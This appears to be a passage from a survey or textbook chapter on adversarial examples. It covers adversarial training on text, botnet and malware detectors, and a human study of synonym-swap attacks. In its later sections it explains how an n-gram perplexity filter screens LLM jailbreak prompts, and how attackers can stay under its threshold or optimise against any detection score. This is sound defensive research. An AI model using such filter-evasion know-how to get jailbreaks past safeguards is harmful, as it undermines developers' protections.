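| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
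| Botnet "Neris" | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Botnet "Rbot" | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Botnet "Virut" | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

Malware stands out on both measures, but the measures do not explain why protection was complete for botnets and only partial for text. The distances match more closely for text, where TextFooler, the counterpart of FENCE, moved examples about as far as the misspellings did. On two of the botnets, FENCE moved examples about four times as far as gradient descent did. The third condition may matter more here, because both botnet attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port. A model that learned to resist changes to that feature was therefore protected against both attacks.

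For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that TextFooler's examples cover more of the space. But they measure spread by summing every example's distance from the centre of the examples, so an attack that succeeds more often, and therefore produces more examples, would score higher even if its examples were no more spread out.

In the malware results, the published standard deviation of aggressiveness is 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for another attack whose mean is 0.02. The second figure is impossible, because aggressiveness cannot be negative and the sample had at most 1,500 files. If the larger number belongs to AIMED, a few extreme files probably account for much of its average of 42.26. The malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradients, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran gradient descent on a separate neural network. Part of the failure may be due to the difference between the two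 models.

The researchers also trained the malware detector on examples from the MoEvA2 attack. These examples satisfied the known constraints on program files but were not guaranteed to correspond to working programs. The detector then classified 75.8% of AIMED's examples correctly, slightly fewer than before. This suggests that training on examples that satisfy written constraints is not enough.

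#### A later test on malware

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found a similar gap with a neural network that turns each program into an image. Projected gradient descent on the image fooled the undefended detector every time, but the altered image need not correspond to any program. An attack that altered the program itself while keeping it working succeeded about 13% of the time.

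Training on either attack protected against that attack. Training on working malware cut that attack's success rate to about 5%, but gradient descent still succeeded every time. Training on gradient descent did not reliably help against working malware, and for two of the three detection thresholds nearly all the networks trained this way did no better than the undefended one. This result is less certain than the previous one, because the working-malware attack succeeded only 13% of the time against the undefended network, which left little room for improvement. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the threat as well as the model. They tested only malware that all nine of their detectors had caught before the attack.

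### How people judge adversarial text

TextFooler and PWWS counted as realistic in the hardening experiments because swapping in synonyms should leave the meaning and grammar intact. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested whether it does with 378 people. The texts were film and service reviews of up to 50 words, which nine attacks had altered to flip a classifier's verdict between positive and negative. Each participant first saw five altered and five original reviews without knowing which were which.

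| | Original | All nine attacks | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People gave the correct label | 88.8% | 71.9% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| People suspected a computer had altered the text | 21.4% | 60.3% | 61.5% | 65.5% |

TextFooler's reviews mostly kept their labels, so they were valid, but they were not realistic, because people suspected them almost three times as often as the originals. For two of the other attacks, people gave the correct label only 55.4% of the time, barely better than guessing between positive and negative, so the classifier's changed answer may have been correct.

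People suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated as unclear, but only 26% of those they found very clear. Automatic checks were a poor substitute for readers. A grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews, while people who saw each review beside its original said the attack had introduced errors in 40.6%.

The participants knew that a program might have replaced some words, which probably made them more suspicious than ordinary readers. The study included equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts where possible, but an attacker could send only the lightly altered ones. Suspicion alone would also make a poor filter, because if one review in 100 were altered and people reacted as they did in the study, fewer than 3% of the reviews they suspected would be altered.

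How much these judgements matter depends on the attacker's goal. Awkward wording can ruin a phishing email, which has to convince its reader, but it won't make anyone suspicious if only a machine processes the text. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to say which systems an attack is meant for before choosing how to evaluate it.

### Perplexity as a plausibility test for prompts

Language models receive text directly from users, including prompts designed to get answers the model's developers trained it to refuse. Some of these prompts contain strings of characters that no one would normally write. One defence is to reject prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

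The usual choice is a neural language model, but Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, use counts of word pairs. They took a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and online discussions, and counted how often each token follows each other token. The probability of token $w_n$ after $w_{n-1}$ is

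$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

where $C$ is the number of times that the pair or the single token occurs. They add 1 to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the collection does not get a probability of zero.

The perplexity of eight consecutive tokens, which contain seven pairs, is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

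The filter measures perplexity over a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs of adjacent tokens. If the second token in every pair had a one in 100 chance of following the first, the perplexity would be 100. If the chance were one in a million for one pair, the perplexity would rise to about 370, and if it were one in a million for all seven, the perplexity would be a million. The filter moves the window along the prompt, so it doesn't average a short stretch of nonsense with a long stretch of ordinary writing.

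Boreiko and colleagues set the perplexity threshold at 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of ordinary text that they had kept out of the counts. It also let through 99.9% of a separate collection of instructions for language models. The limit is generous, since a model that considered all 32,000 tokens in their vocabulary equally likely would have a perplexity of 32,000. A passage can therefore be harder to predict than it would be by random guessing and still pass. Ordinary text sometimes scores that high because unusual names and fragments of code contain many rare pairs.

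#### Why they chose counts

A neural network's perplexity is a single number produced by billions of calculations, and it is hard to say why it is high. With counts, one can list the seven pairs and see which is rare and how often it occurred. One can also look up where a pair came from. Some pairs in the prompts studied were common mainly in code or Reddit posts.

Counts also provide the same standard for every language model, whereas a prompt's perplexity varies from one neural model to another. A neural score may have adversarial examples too. Looking up a pair is fast, which matters for testing. If a score takes a lot of computation, a defence may appear strong only because few people have the computing power to attack it properly.

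This simple filter counts only neighbouring tokens, so a nonsensical sentence can pass if every pair in it is common. Like other tests that reject only low likelihoods, it also accepts dull or repetitive text. In Boreiko and colleagues' experiments, the limit only modestly reduced the success of attacks designed to stay within it.

### Scores that attackers optimise against

A test on existing adversarial examples shows how a score treats inputs whose makers paid no attention to it. Once a defender starts using the score, an attacker can treat it as one more condition. For a score $s$ that rejects anything above a threshold $\theta$, the attacker now looks for an input $x'$ that

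$$\text{fools the model, achieves the goal, is feasible, and has } s(x') \le \theta$$

The score's accuracy on older examples is weak evidence about whether such an input exists or how hard it is to find. The feature-distance detector described earlier failed this way once the attack's objective included the distance.

Gilmer and colleagues explain the difference by who moves first. An attacker who must commit to a method first produces inputs from a fixed distribution, which the defender can sample and learn to recognise. If the defender moves first, the attacker can adapt to the defence, so there is no fixed distribution to learn. Many early detectors of adversarial examples looked effective until Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated them with attacks that took the detectors into account. Gilmer and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being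 useful once people optimise for it.

Calibrating a filter so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes does not remove the problem, because any number of harmful prompts may pass too. A company can use that figure to estimate how many customers the filter will inconvenience. To find out how much protection the filter provides, someone has to attack the model and the filter together and measure how much harder or more expensive it has become to succeed.

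A filter that fails this test in the worst case may still be useful if it blocks the easiest attacks. Nasr and colleagues' practical aim is to make the neural network strong enough that it is no longer the weakest part of the system. Gilmer and colleagues give an older example, a spam filter built to recognise deliberately misspelled words. The filter could still make mistakes, but it countered a trick that spammers were using at the time.
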